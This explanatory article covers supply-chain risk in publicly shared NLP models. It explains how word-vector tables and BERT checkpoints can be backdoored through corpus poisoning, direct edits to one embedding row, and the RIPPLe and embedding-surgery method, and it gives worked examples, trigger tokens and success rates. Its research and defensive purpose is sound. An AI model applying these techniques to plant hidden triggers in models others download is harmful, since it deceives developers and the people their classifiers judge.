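# Supply-chain risk from publicly shared pretrained NLP models and their embedding layers

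## How pretrained word vectors and checkpoints are stored, shared and reused

Software that classifies, searches or generates text usually contains a language model, which consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn text into predictions. Computing good weights takes more data and computing power than most developers have, so they download weights that a company, university group or stranger has posted online and adapt them to their own purpose. Natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such software, has worked this way since the 2010s, first with tables of word vectors and later with whole models.

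Reusing pretrained weights carries a supply-chain risk, as reusing any software component does. Someone who alters the weights before they reach the developer can change how the finished product behaves, and ordinary tests may not reveal it. In one form of the attack, the attacker changes only the numbers for a single word in the model's input table. Such a small change can matter because of how a model takes in text and how model files pass from one user to the next.

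### Tokens and the embedding matrix

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with an identifying number. The complete list of tokens is the vocabulary. BERT-base-uncased, a model Google published in 2018 that is still widely used, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so "embeddings" becomes "em", "bed", "ding" and "s".

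The number that identifies each token is only a label, and its size has no meaning. The model first replaces each label with a vector, a list of numbers that training can adjust. These vectors are stored in the embedding matrix, which has one row per token. In BERT-base-uncased, the matrix has 30,522 rows of 768 numbers each, or 23,440,896 numbers in total, a little over a fifth of the model's roughly 110 million weights.

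BERT embeds a token by copying the token's row from the embedding table. Textbooks often write this as a multiplication, xE, where E is the table and x is a list of 30,522 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in position i. The product is row i of E, because the zeros cancel every other row. If token i does not occur in a text, row i has no effect on how BERT encodes that text. At the usual four bytes per number, the row takes up about 3 kilobytes of a file of about 440 megabytes.

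After the lookup, BERT adds a vector for the token's position and another for its text segment. The sums then pass through twelve layers, each of which recalculates every token's vector using the other tokens' vectors. Some generative models use the embedding matrix again at the output to score candidates for the next token, so in those models a row also affects the scores.

"Embedding" can also refer to static word vectors, such as the word2vec and GloVe files of the 2010s, which contain only a table with one fixed vector per word. "Bank" therefore has the same vector in a sentence about a river as in one about loans. In a full model, the table row is only a starting value, and later layers produce different vectors for the two uses. Static tables are still shared. For example, natzx94, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers *potion-multilingual-128M-int8*, a copy of another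 group's table for 101 languages, compressed from 512.4 to 130.1 megabytes.

A text-embedding model is a full model that turns a whole sentence or document into one vector, so that search software can compare texts by comparing their vectors. Its first layer is an embedding matrix, as in any other language model. In all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular small model, the matrix has 30,522 rows, one for each token in BERT's vocabulary, with 384 numbers in each row. The matrix contains 11.7 million of the model's 22.7 million weights, or just over half.

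### Pretraining, fine-tuning and checkpoints

Developers build most language software in two stages. In pretraining, an organisation with large computers trains a model on a great deal of unlabelled text. BERT's task was mainly to guess hidden words. In fine-tuning, a user continues the training on a smaller dataset of their own, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative".

Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) fine-tuned BERT with three passes over each labelled dataset, in batches of 32 examples, at a learning rate of 0.00002. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and a value this small keeps the model close to where pretraining left it. This preserves what the model learned in pretraining, as the user wants, but it also means that a flaw in the downloaded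 weights may survive.

A checkpoint is a file, or set of files, containing all the weights of a trained model. Fine-tuning a pretrained checkpoint produces a new one, which the fine-tuner can upload for somebody else to fine-tune.

### What a model repository contains

Most checkpoints reach their users through a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. The largest belongs to the company Hugging Face. Each model there has a repository, a folder with a history of its changes, and a typical one contains:

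- the weights, in one file or, for large models, in many;
- the tokenizer's files, with the vocabulary and the rules for splitting words;
- a configuration file, which gives the type of model, the number of layers, the length of the embedding rows and similar settings;
- for conversational models, a chat template, a pattern that arranges the user's messages and any instructions into the single text that the model expects;
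- sometimes Python code, if the standard software does not support the model's design;
- a model card, the description that visitors read.

A model's behaviour depends on its vocabulary file as well as its weights. If someone swaps two entries in that file, the model looks up each word's embedding in the other word's row, even though the published weights are unchanged.

Loading all this takes a few lines of code. The page for Amazon's *Ergo*, a model released in December 2026 with 598 billion parameters (weights), has a sample program that gives the repository's name. A software library then fetches the tokenizer and weights and applies the chat template. The program doesn't specify a version, so it gets whatever the repository holds on the day it runs.

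Pickle, one of three common file formats, is Python's built-in way of saving objects. PyTorch, the most common software for training models, relied on it for years. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which the computer carries out when it loads the file. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains that one of these instructions calls a function with arguments that the file supplies, so a harmful file can run commands on the machine that opens it.

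Safetensors is a newer format that stores only arrays of numbers with their names and shapes. It can't store a program or the model's architecture, so the architecture has to come from the configuration file. GGUF comes from llama.cpp, a project for running models on ordinary computers. It stores the weights, the tokenizer, the settings and often the chat template in a single file, usually after the weights have been quantized, or rounded to fewer bits. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's own mid-year report, the number of repositories marked as GGUF rose by 464% in seven months.

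Pickle is dangerous because commands can be hidden in the file. An altered weight is a different problem, because it is an ordinary number and can be stored in any of the three formats.

### From the publisher to the product

Few developers get their model directly from the organisation that trained it. Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring report on open-source AI that independent developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of these developers compress, adapt and republish other people's models.

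A firm might sort letters from customers with a version of Qwen3.8-27B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026. The weights could pass through six parties, and someone could alter them at each point.

1. The publisher. Alibaba trains the model, saves a checkpoint and uploads it. An employee could change the weights before release, and so could an intruder on the training servers. The public would then have no earlier copy to compare with the download.

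2. The hub. Hugging Face stores the files and sends them to anyone who asks for the repository by name. Whoever took over the publisher's account could replace them, and so could an intruder in the hub's own systems. The second possibility is not far-fetched: AI models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, as Stan reported in *Hugging Face CEO* (2026). The AI Wire, in its summary of the company's account, mentions no altered weights. An attacker can also do without a break-in. Casey and colleagues assume one with an ordinary user account who uploads a harmful model under the guise of a genuine one.

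3. The fine-tuner. Somebody downloads the model, trains it further on business letters and uploads the result. Models built on the Qwen family number more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn figures. The fine-tuner has control of every weight and a good reason to change them, so a difference from Alibaba's file proves nothing.

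4. The format converter. Another user turns the fine-tuned checkpoint into a GGUF file that runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding changes a large share of the numbers slightly, and a deliberate change could sit among the accidental ones.

5. The mirror. A company or a volunteer keeps a second copy elsewhere, for speed or because the hub is hard to reach. Whoever runs the mirror could serve a different file. A mirror is supposed to be exact, however, so here a plain comparison would expose the change, provided the user has a reference copy: the same weights from a source they trust.

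6. The product. The firm's engineers copy the file to their servers, perhaps after some fine-tuning of their own. An insider could still alter it there. The customers see only what happens to their letters.

Many models skip some of these stages. A small BERT classifier, for example, often goes straight from the hub to the fine-tuner to the product. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues thought it easy to imagine an attacker pretending to run a mirror of a standard model, or offering weights specialised for some field. Specialised weights are in demand. In April 2026, Hugging Face's counters showed 2.43 million downloads for Bio_ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for medical notes, and 249,000 for a legal version.

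The converter has since become at least as important. The AI Wire reports that Qwen's own team had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Some conversions are downloaded far more often than the original. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 117,000 downloads of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from its publisher's repository and 1.38 million of a GGUF version from another group, ISTA-DASLab. A model called flint had 14,000 downloads, while the version converted by Unsloth, an account that specialises in such work, had 178,000. People also build on the converters' copies. Constellation Research, quoting the hub's mid-year report, lists Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivative models, behind Qwen and Google.

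Users who pick the most popular file often get one that the model's maker did not produce. They lack provenance, meaning evidence of who produced the file and whether it has changed since. None of this is evidence of tampering, and the converters do useful work.

### The size of the hub and its most downloaded models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports that Hugging Face has been the main place for sharing model weights since 2019. The site had 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later. On 28 October 2026, its own counter showed 3,192,960.

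Downloads are concentrated in a small share of these models. The AI Wire reported at mid-year that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In the spring, Hugging Face put the 200 most popular models' share of downloads at 49.6%. An altered file in one of those 200 repositories would reach many users, though more people are presumably watching those files too.

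The most downloaded models are mostly small and unglamorous. In July 2026, Hugging Face counted 254 million downloads for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a text-embedding model with half its weights in the token embedding table, and 95.3 million for BERT-base-uncased. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a newer text-embedding model, had 10.8 million. Qwen3.8-27B, a very popular generative model in 2026, had 7.52 million in late October.

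These counters cover about a month rather than a model's lifetime. That explains how morinaga (2026), in *BERT-base-uncased, Electra, and why fill-mask models lead production NLP downloads*, could give a lower figure for BERT in September, 58 million, since a running total cannot fall. It also fits the 1.55 billion downloads that The AI Wire reports for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 over seven months, an average of about 220 million a month.

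Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found the same pattern in a wider sample, the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. Models that generate text made up 17.6% of the downloads, less than the combined share of models that embed, compare or rank texts. The older, smaller kind of model on which researchers first demonstrated poisoned weights is therefore still heavily used.

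It is harder to say how heavily these models are used. A download is a retrieval of files, as Friedman points out, and Hugging Face notes that automated systems inflate the counts for small models. One company's test server may fetch the same model every hour, so 254 million downloads represent far fewer than 254 million users. Repeated downloads still matter for supply-chain risk, because a server that fetches a model afresh without specifying a version will also pick up any changes made since its last download.

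Download totals from different sources are also hard to compare. Longpre and colleagues work with 2.2 billion downloads over the five years to August 2025, while Friedman's percentages imply about 2.8 billion in roughly a month for the 3,000 models he covers. Growth alone can hardly explain the difference, so the two probably count different things.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

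Suppose a developer downloads a checkpoint and fine-tunes it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model works well, but an attacker has altered the checkpoint so that the model labels any review containing the unusual word "cf" as positive.

The planted behaviour is a backdoor, and "cf" is its trigger. "Positive" is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. In one example from Kurita and colleagues' paper, the model gave a 0.10% probability that a review calling a film lifeless was positive. With "cf" in the middle of the sentence, the probability was 100%. The same method would let a spammer past a spam filter, with "not spam" as the target label.

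An attacker needs a trigger that doesn't change the text's meaning and that people rarely use by accident. A backdoor triggered by "the" would activate in almost every review, and the developer would notice at once. Kurita and colleagues add that fine-tuning would probably overwrite it, since the word appears so often in the training data.

Weight poisoning means altering a model's weights so that it carries a backdoor when others use it. Embedding poisoning is a narrower form in which the attacker changes only the trigger token's row of the embedding matrix. Both differ from the better-known adversarial examples, where the attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for wording that fools it.

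Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs from other classes that the model gives the attacker's target label once the trigger is inserted. Suppose a test set has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, the trigger is "cf", and the target label is positive. If the model labels 920 of the 1,000 original reviews correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. The tester then inserts "cf" into the 500 negative reviews, and if the model labels 490 of them positive, its attack success rate is 98%. The attack success rate excludes the positive reviews because they already have the target label.

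Kurita and colleagues call the second number the label flip rate. An untampered BERT model they tested had a clean accuracy of 92.9% on film reviews and a label flip rate of 4.2%. Every classifier mistakes a few negative reviews for positive ones, with or without "cf", so an attack's success rate should be compared with a baseline of a few per cent rather than zero.

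## 2013 to 2020: shared word vectors and how they can be manipulated

Google's *word2vec* team opened a project page in July 2013, where they published a program for computing word vectors and a table of ready-made vectors for people who did not want to run it. They had trained these vectors on about 100 billion words of Google News. The table has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases.

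It was easy to use. McCormick (2016) explained on a programming blog how to download the 1.5-gigabyte file and load it with one line of Gensim, a Python library for word vectors. The only obstacle was memory, because the unpacked table holds 900 million numbers.

Stanford University's language group released GloVe in August 2014, with separate tables trained on Wikipedia and news, on web pages, and on tweets. The largest covers 2.2 million words. Facebook's fastText project then added many more languages, with 294 in *Wiki word vectors* and 157 in the newer *Word vectors for 157 languages*, which also draws on web text. Its tables come in binary and plain-text versions. fastText's *English word vectors* explains that the first line of a text file gives the number of words and the vector length, and each later line holds one word followed by its numbers. A ten-line script can read such a file,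 and anyone can change a line in it with a text editor.

Developers used these tables in two main ways. Some froze the vectors and trained only the classifier that used them. Others copied the table into the first layer of a neural network and trained it with the other layers. Search engines could also use a table without further training, for instance to add related words to a query.

### What users could check

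None of the three project pages lists a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Someone who downloads a table from its original publisher therefore can't check the file against a published value.

In *New download API for pretrained NLP models and datasets in Gensim*, Saini announced a tool that downloads a table of word vectors by name. Websites offering such files kept going offline, so Gensim's developers put their own copies in a single GitHub project, recorded a checksum for each and promised never to change a published file. The downloader computes the checksum of each file it receives and rejects the file if the result differs from the recorded value.

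This catches a broken download but offers much less protection against an attacker. The expected checksum comes from the same GitHub project as the file, so anyone who could replace one could probably replace the other. The tool also downloads a short Python script for each table and runs it unchecked. Once a table is on the user's disk, the tool skips the checksum comparison on later loads.

Gordon Mohr, a Gensim contributor, advised against using the library's downloader in *noob question* (Becker, 2024), a thread on the Gensim mailing list, partly because of the risk of supply-chain attacks. Mohr recommended getting the files from the original publisher's website instead. This removes one party from the supply chain but also loses the only checksum available.

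Many copies of these vectors are still in circulation. Gensim's *Releases* include a fastText table of 999,999 vectors, and a Hugging Face repository named *Word2Vec* holds the Google News vectors. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) presented new Stanford vectors trained on text collected up to 2024, because the old ones had no entry for words such as "covid". They argue that static vectors remain useful where data or computing power is scarce and where researchers want an interpretable model.

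Carlson and colleagues tested the vectors frozen. On news articles from 2023, a program for finding names scored 84.6 with the new 50-number vectors and 82.1 with the old ones, but the gap shrank to 0.4 points with 300-number vectors. (The score, F1, combines the share of names found with the share of guesses that are right.) They also concede that the 2014 team did not carefully document its data versions or preprocessing, so no one can check an old GloVe file by rebuilding it from the same text.

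### From word counts to distances

An attacker can influence word vectors without modifying these files, because the vectors are trained on text that strangers can write, such as Wikipedia articles and tweets. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) showed how to choose additions to that text that move a particular word's vector to a chosen position.

Training starts by counting how often each pair of words occurs close together, with nearer pairs counting for more. Call this count C(u,v). GloVe then gives each word u two vectors, a word vector w and a context vector c, and adjusts them, along with a correction b for each word's frequency, until

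w(u) · c(v) + b(u) + b(v) ≈ log C(u,v).

The published vector is the sum e(u) = w(u) + c(u). Multiplying out the product of two published vectors gives

e(u) · e(v) = [w(u) · c(v) + c(u) · w(v)] + [w(u) · w(v) + c(u) · c(v)].

The first bracket grows when two words often occur together, as "polar" and "bear" do. The second seems to reflect whether two words appear near the same other words. "Horrible" and "terrible" rarely occur together, and "terrible" ranks only 3,675th among words by how strongly they co-occur with "horrible". Yet in a GloVe table trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" is among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible", because the same words surround both.

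Schuster and colleagues turned this into an estimate that an attacker can compute from counts alone. They defined M(u,v) as log C(u,v) minus a discount for each word's frequency, or zero if the result is negative. The estimate averages M(u,v), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with the cosine similarity of the two words' full rows of M, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Over 250,000 word pairs, the estimate had a correlation of 0.56 with the real similarities in a GloVe table. That correlation is only moderate, but the attack only requires that raising the estimate also raises the real similarity after retraining.

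The attacker picks a source word s and one of two objectives. A rank attacker wants s to be among the r nearest neighbours of a target word, with as few additions to the text as possible. A distance attacker has a fixed budget of additions and uses it to bring s closer to one set of words, POS, and push it away from another, NEG. The quantity to maximise is

J = [sum of cos(s,t) over t in POS − sum of cos(s,t) over t in NEG] / (|POS| + |NEG|).

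The search is greedy. Starting with no changes, it tries raising each dictionary word's count with s by amounts between 0.2 and 6. It makes the change that improves the objective most per unit of added text, then repeats until it reaches the target or uses up the budget. For a budget of 1,250 sequences, the search took 3.5 minutes on average with one graphics card.

The attacker then turns the new counts into text. Some of the added sequences contain only the source and target words. The others have eleven words, with the source word in the middle and five words on each side that tend to appear near the target. The attacker adds these sequences to the corpus and waits for someone to train on it.

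Schuster and colleagues tried this on 100 random pairs of fairly common words, using a full copy of Wikipedia. The attack changed the source word's median rank among the target's neighbours from 192,073 to 2. Word2vec was harder to manipulate, with a median rank of 37 for the same budget and 10 for twice the budget. An attacker who planned with only a tenth of Wikipedia did about as well as one who had all of it.

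### Effects on search, name recognition and translation

In the résumé experiment, a hypothetical job applicant wants to appear in searches for "iOS". Recruiters' software often adds each query word's nearest neighbours in a vector table to the search. The applicant puts a made-up string in the résumé, perhaps disguised as a Twitter handle, and poisons the corpus so that the string becomes the nearest neighbour of "iOS".

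The experiment used about 2,000 real résumés, 700 job titles as queries and 18 target words. In GloVe, the made-up string became the nearest neighbour of 17 targets, with an average of 661 added sequences. A smaller version of the attack, with 211, succeeded for 11. In word2vec, the string became the nearest neighbour of 7 targets. When the software added one neighbour per word, the applicant's median position rose from 88th to 1st for a search on the target word alone, and from 103rd to 6th for a whole job title. Applicants who instead added the target's real nearest neighbour to the résumé (for "iOS", that means claiming to know Android) did much worse.

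For name recognition, the researchers trained GloVe on 45 million English tweets and tried to hide about 65 company names by moving their vectors towards those of place names. Before the attack, their fuller recogniser, which also used spelling and context, identified 12 of the companies and mistook 4 for places. With the largest set of additions, it identified 6 and mistook 19 for places. The researchers also tried to move the vector of a new word, "evilcorporation", towards those of well-known companies. To exclude the effect of the word's spelling, they assigned its vector to the real companies in the test data. With 2,500 added sequences, the same recogniser found 25 of these companies instead of 7. Its overall F1 score changed by less than 0.01, so its owner would not have noticed the attack from the usual test.

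Altering English text can affect translation into other languages. A common way to build a dictionary from word vectors is to align the English table with another language's and find the nearest word. In the translation test, Schuster and colleagues invented English words and, by altering only the English text, moved each one next to one of 50 real English words. When the system translated the real word correctly, it gave the invented word the same translation 72% of the time in Spanish, 58% in Italian and 51% in German.

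### Why filtering the text did not stop the attack

The added sequences are not grammatical, so a publisher could try to filter them out before training. Schuster and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an early generative model that can score how unlikely a sentence is. A filter strict enough to remove 80% of the attack text also removed 20% of the genuine tweets.

The attacker can adapt by surrounding the made-up word with text copied from the existing corpus, five consecutive words on each side, so that most of the sequence reads like ordinary language. In a sample of 2 million tweets, this variant needed 81 sequences, compared with 41 for the original attack. When the researchers applied a severe filter that discarded the less likely half of the corpus, the original attack failed for most words, but with the copied text the made-up word's median rank only slipped from 1 to 2. Removing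 80% of these sequences would have meant discarding 70% of the real tweets.

The researchers inserted the sequences into their own copies of the data and did not test whether Wikipedia's editors would have left several hundred odd strings in place. A real attacker would also have to wait for a new training run, and those are rare. The new GloVe tables came eleven years after the first ones. Getting into the vocabulary would have been easy, though. For the new Wikipedia-based table, Carlson and colleagues kept every word that occurred at least 20 times, and the résumé attack used far more repetitions than that.

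### Changing the finished table

Someone who can edit the finished table doesn't have to estimate distances, search for counts or wait for retraining. They can replace the vector on the word's line with the one they want and leave every other line unchanged.

An attacker who wants to poison the corpus needs only to post text in public. The altered vectors then appear in the publisher's official file, so comparing a download with the official copy doesn't reveal the attack. To alter the table, an attacker must control a file on its way to users, and comparing that file with a reference copy would expose the changed line.

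An example with three numbers per word shows how little has to change. Suppose a frozen sentiment classifier adds up the vectors of the words in a review, multiplies the three totals by the weights 2, 1 and −1, and adds the results. It labels the review positive if the final score is above zero. Each word then makes a fixed contribution:

| Word | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
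| film | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| dull | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| lovely | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| cf, as published | (0, 2, 2) | 0 |
| cf, as altered | (2, 0, 2) | 2 |

With the published table, "dull film" and "dull film cf" both score −1. With the altered table, "dull film" still scores −1, but "dull film cf" scores 1, so the classifier labels it positive. The classifier's own weights are the same in both cases. The vector for "cf" also has the same length in both tables, the square root of 8, so a check for unusually long vectors would not flag it.

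The attacker did not need to know the weights. The altered vector is exactly twice the vector for "lovely", so any classifier of this kind that counts "lovely" as praise will count "cf" as twice as much praise. But a review that uses "dull" twice scores 0 with one "cf" and stays negative, so the attacker would have to insert the trigger again or choose a longer vector, which would be easier to notice.

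Training the table further, instead of freezing it, might not repair the damage. Training on a labelled review adjusts the vectors of the words in that review, so if "cf" never appears in the user's data, its vector gets no such adjustment.

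## 2020 to 2021: poisoned checkpoints that keep their backdoor after fine-tuning

When developers moved from tables of word vectors to whole models such as BERT, attackers faced a new obstacle because fine-tuning a downloaded checkpoint usually changes every layer. A backdoor must therefore survive further training by someone else, with data and settings the attacker may never see.

### BadNets and the case for fine-tuning as a cure

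Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers. They trained a model to recognise US traffic signs and added copies of the training photos with a small sticker on the sign and a false label. The model misclassified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of that of a model trained on clean data. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified a photo of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

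Gu and colleagues then imitated a user who downloads the American model and adapts it to Swedish signs, retraining the last three layers and leaving the earlier, shape-detecting layers unchanged. The new model's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a model built from a clean American one. The backdoor had survived, but only weakly. They strengthened it by multiplying the weights leading into the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, which lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on ordinary signs.

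Those neurons were in a layer that the user never retrained, so the experiment could not show what happens when fine-tuning changes the whole model. A network trained on new data tends to lose what it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, so a developer who fine-tuned all of BERT on clean data could reasonably have expected to overwrite a planted behaviour.

### The two-level problem and the RIPPLe penalty

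Kurita and colleagues set out to make weights that withstand this. Let θ stand for all the weights of a model. The fine-tuning loss L_FT(θ) is low when the model does the user's task well, and the poisoning loss L_P(θ) is low when inputs with the trigger get the target label. If FT(θ) is the set of weights that the user ends up with after starting from θ, the attacker wants

θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ)).

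Fine-tuning is itself a search for weights that make L_FT small, so one minimisation sits inside another:

θ_P = arg min L_P(arg min L_FT(θ)).

Solving this directly is impractical because the attacker would have to repeat the user's entire fine-tuning run to judge each candidate θ. The simplest shortcut is to ignore the user's fine-tuning and train on poisoned examples until L_P(θ) is low. Kurita and colleagues used this as their baseline and named it BadNet after the earlier work.

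Their own method looks one step ahead. Let g_P and g_FT be the gradients of the two losses, the directions in which each rises fastest. A fine-tuning step with learning rate η moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_FT, and the poisoning loss changes by

L_P(θ − ηg_FT) − L_P(θ) = −η(g_P · g_FT) + O(η²).

The last term stands for everything of order η² and smaller, so for a small step the effect on the backdoor depends on the sign of the inner product g_P · g_FT. If it is positive, the user's training lowers the poisoning loss and strengthens the backdoor, and if it is negative, the step weakens it.

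For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with g_P = (2, 1) and η = 0.01. If g_FT = (1, 1), the inner product is 3 and the poisoning loss falls by about 0.03. If g_FT = (−1, 1), the inner product is −1 and the loss rises by about 0.01.

RIPPLe, short for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, adds a penalty for the second case. The attacker minimises

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −g_P · g_FT),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the value used for most of the experiments, the penalty in the example is 0 when g_FT = (1, 1) and 0.1 when g_FT = (−1, 1). Training therefore favours weights at which the user's first step does not undo the backdoor. The calculation covers only that step, though, and a user takes thousands.

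The attacker also needs data to compute g_FT. Kurita and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. One has the user's dataset, which is realistic if the user trains on a public benchmark. The other has only a dataset for a similar task, such as Amazon product reviews in place of film reviews. They assumed that neither knows the user's learning rate or optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights).

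### Embedding surgery

Fine-tuning a language model barely changes the embedding row of a word that is rare in the user's data, so the attacker can also put a useful vector in that row before applying RIPPLe. Kurita and colleagues call this embedding surgery and carry it out in three steps.

1. Choose ten words associated with the target label. The attacker trains a simple classifier on word counts, which gives each word a weight w, and ranks the words by w / log(D/(1 + f)). Here f is the word's frequency in the training text and D is the size of that text. The division favours common words, which are more likely to keep their meaning from one domain to another. For IMDb film reviews, the ten included "great", "excellent", "wonderful" and "7", presumably from marks out of ten.

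2. Fine-tune a clean copy of BERT on the available data and average the ten words' embedding rows from that copy. An average depends less on the peculiarities of any one word.

3. Copy this average into the trigger's row in the model to be poisoned.

Poison training then starts with an embedding for "cf" that resembles the model's embeddings for words of praise, and RIPPLe adjusts the weights from there. The combination of this starting point and RIPPLe is called RIPPLES.

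### Results on sentiment, toxicity and spam

Kurita and colleagues used five rare triggers: "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". They inserted more triggers into longer texts, with one in each film review from the SST-2 dataset (about 11 words on average), three in each post from the OffensEval toxicity dataset (about 32 words) and 30 in each email from the Enron spam dataset (about 328 words). The target labels were "positive", "non-toxic" and "not spam", respectively.

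In the table, the first number in each cell is the attack success rate after fine-tuning at the usual learning rate of 0.00002. The second is performance on clean data, measured by accuracy for sentiment and by macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) for toxicity and spam.

| Task and attacker's data | BadNet | RIPPLe | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, user's dataset | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
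| Sentiment, IMDb | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
| Toxicity, user's dataset | 99.2 / 78.3 | 100 / 79.3 | 100 / 79.3 |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw comments | 74.2 / 81.2 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 96.7 / 80.7 |
| Spam, user's dataset | 97.1 / 41.0 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 57.8 / 98.8 |
| Spam, Lingspam emails | 97.3 / 41.0 | 24.5 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 68.8 |

Untampered models scored 92.9, 80.2 and 99.0 on clean sentiment, toxicity and spam data. On sentiment, RIPPLES lowered accuracy by less than one point, even when the attacker had only IMDb reviews. BadNet often succeeded too, so on the easier tasks a backdoor could survive fine-tuning without any special method, but the IMDb result shows that BadNet was unreliable.

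The trigger's position made almost no difference. In five runs with "cf" or another trigger at different random positions, the sentiment attack succeeded every time.

The spam attack was much less successful. BadNet got 97% of spam past the filter, but its clean score was 41, about what you would expect from a model that labels nearly everything "not spam", and a user would reject such a model at once. RIPPLe without surgery kept the clean score, but its trigger had no effect, since it let through 0.4% of spam, the same as an untampered model. Only RIPPLES with the user's own dataset combined a working trigger with a good clean score to some extent, getting 57.8% of spam past the filter. Kurita and colleagues think the attack is harder here because these emails contain strong signs of spam, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes, which a few odd tokens cannot outweigh.

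Triggers can also be meaningful words. In a further sentiment test, the researchers used five company names as triggers: Airbnb, Salesforce, Atlassian, Splunk and Nvidia. When the attacker had the user's dataset, RIPPLES caused the model to classify every negative review that mentioned one of these companies as positive, while its accuracy on clean data was 92%. A company could profit from such a backdoor without submitting any inputs itself, because customers would type its name in their reviews.

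### What weakened the attack

The user's choice of learning rate had a large effect on the attack's success. When Kurita and colleagues raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the success rate of RIPPLES on sentiment fell from 100% to 65.0%. Reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 had hardly any effect alone (99.7%), and neither a different optimiser nor a small amount of weight decay lowered the success rate. Combining the higher learning rate with the smaller batch size gave a success rate of 63.1%.

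One possible reason, based on the expansion above, is that RIPPLe controls the term proportional to η but ignores the terms in η², which become about six times as large when η rises by a factor of 2.5. Using the higher learning rate during poisoning as well did not help the attacker. Kurita and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning at a rate close to the point where training breaks down can be an effective countermeasure. However, the higher rate also lowered an untampered model's accuracy by two points, to 90.9%, and the attack still worked on well over half the triggered reviews.

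They used these harsher settings to find out how much each part of the method contributes:

| Attack on sentiment, with the user's dataset | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| Embedding surgery only | 38.6 |
| BadNet | 39.5 |
| BadNet with embedding surgery | 50.7 |
| RIPPLe | 50.5 |
| RIPPLe, then embedding surgery | 34.9 |
| Embedding surgery, then RIPPLe (RIPPLES) | 63.1 |

Surgery alone, without poison training, raised the rate to six times the baseline. This foreshadowed a 2021 attack that changed only the embedding row. Surgery after RIPPLe worked less well than RIPPLe alone, probably because RIPPLe had already fitted the other layers to the row that surgery then replaced.

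### Why a rare token's row hardly moves

Embedding surgery depends on how gradients are computed for the embedding lookup. The gradient for token i's row is a sum with one term for each occurrence of the token in the batch, so if the token never appears in the user's dataset, the gradient is exactly zero at every step.

Weight decay can still change it. This common setting pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, to discourage large values. In the decoupled form usual for BERT, a step multiplies each weight by 1 − ηd, where d is the decay rate. With η = 0.00002 and d = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.9999998. SST-2 has 67,349 training sentences, so 5,700 steps with batches of 32 amount to a little under three passes. After that many steps, the row has

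0.9999998^5,700 ≈ 0.9989

of its original length. It has lost about 0.1%, and its direction is unchanged.

This result depends on the decoupled form of weight decay. The older form adds the decay to the gradient, and Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients so that even a tiny one produces a step about the size of the learning rate. Each number in the unused row would move towards zero by about 0.00002 per step, or 0.11 in total. That exceeds the magnitude of most numbers in BERT's embedding matrix, so a user with the older form could erase the row by accident.

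The argument also applies only to the embedding matrix's use at the input. In generative models that reuse the matrix at the output, training lowers the score of every token that did not come next, so even an absent token's row receives small gradients.

A backdoor can fail after fine-tuning even if the trigger's embedding row is unchanged, because fine-tuning also changes the layers that take the row as input. For example, the triggers in the learning-rate test were chosen for their rarity, so their rows should have moved very little at either rate, yet more than a third of the attack's successes disappeared at the higher rate.

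### Poisoning the lower layers

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) explains why fine-tuning can weaken earlier backdoors. BadNet and RIPPLe compute their loss from the last layer's output, so they put most of the backdoor in the upper layers. Fine-tuning changes those layers most because they adapt to the user's task, while the lower layers hold more general knowledge and change less.

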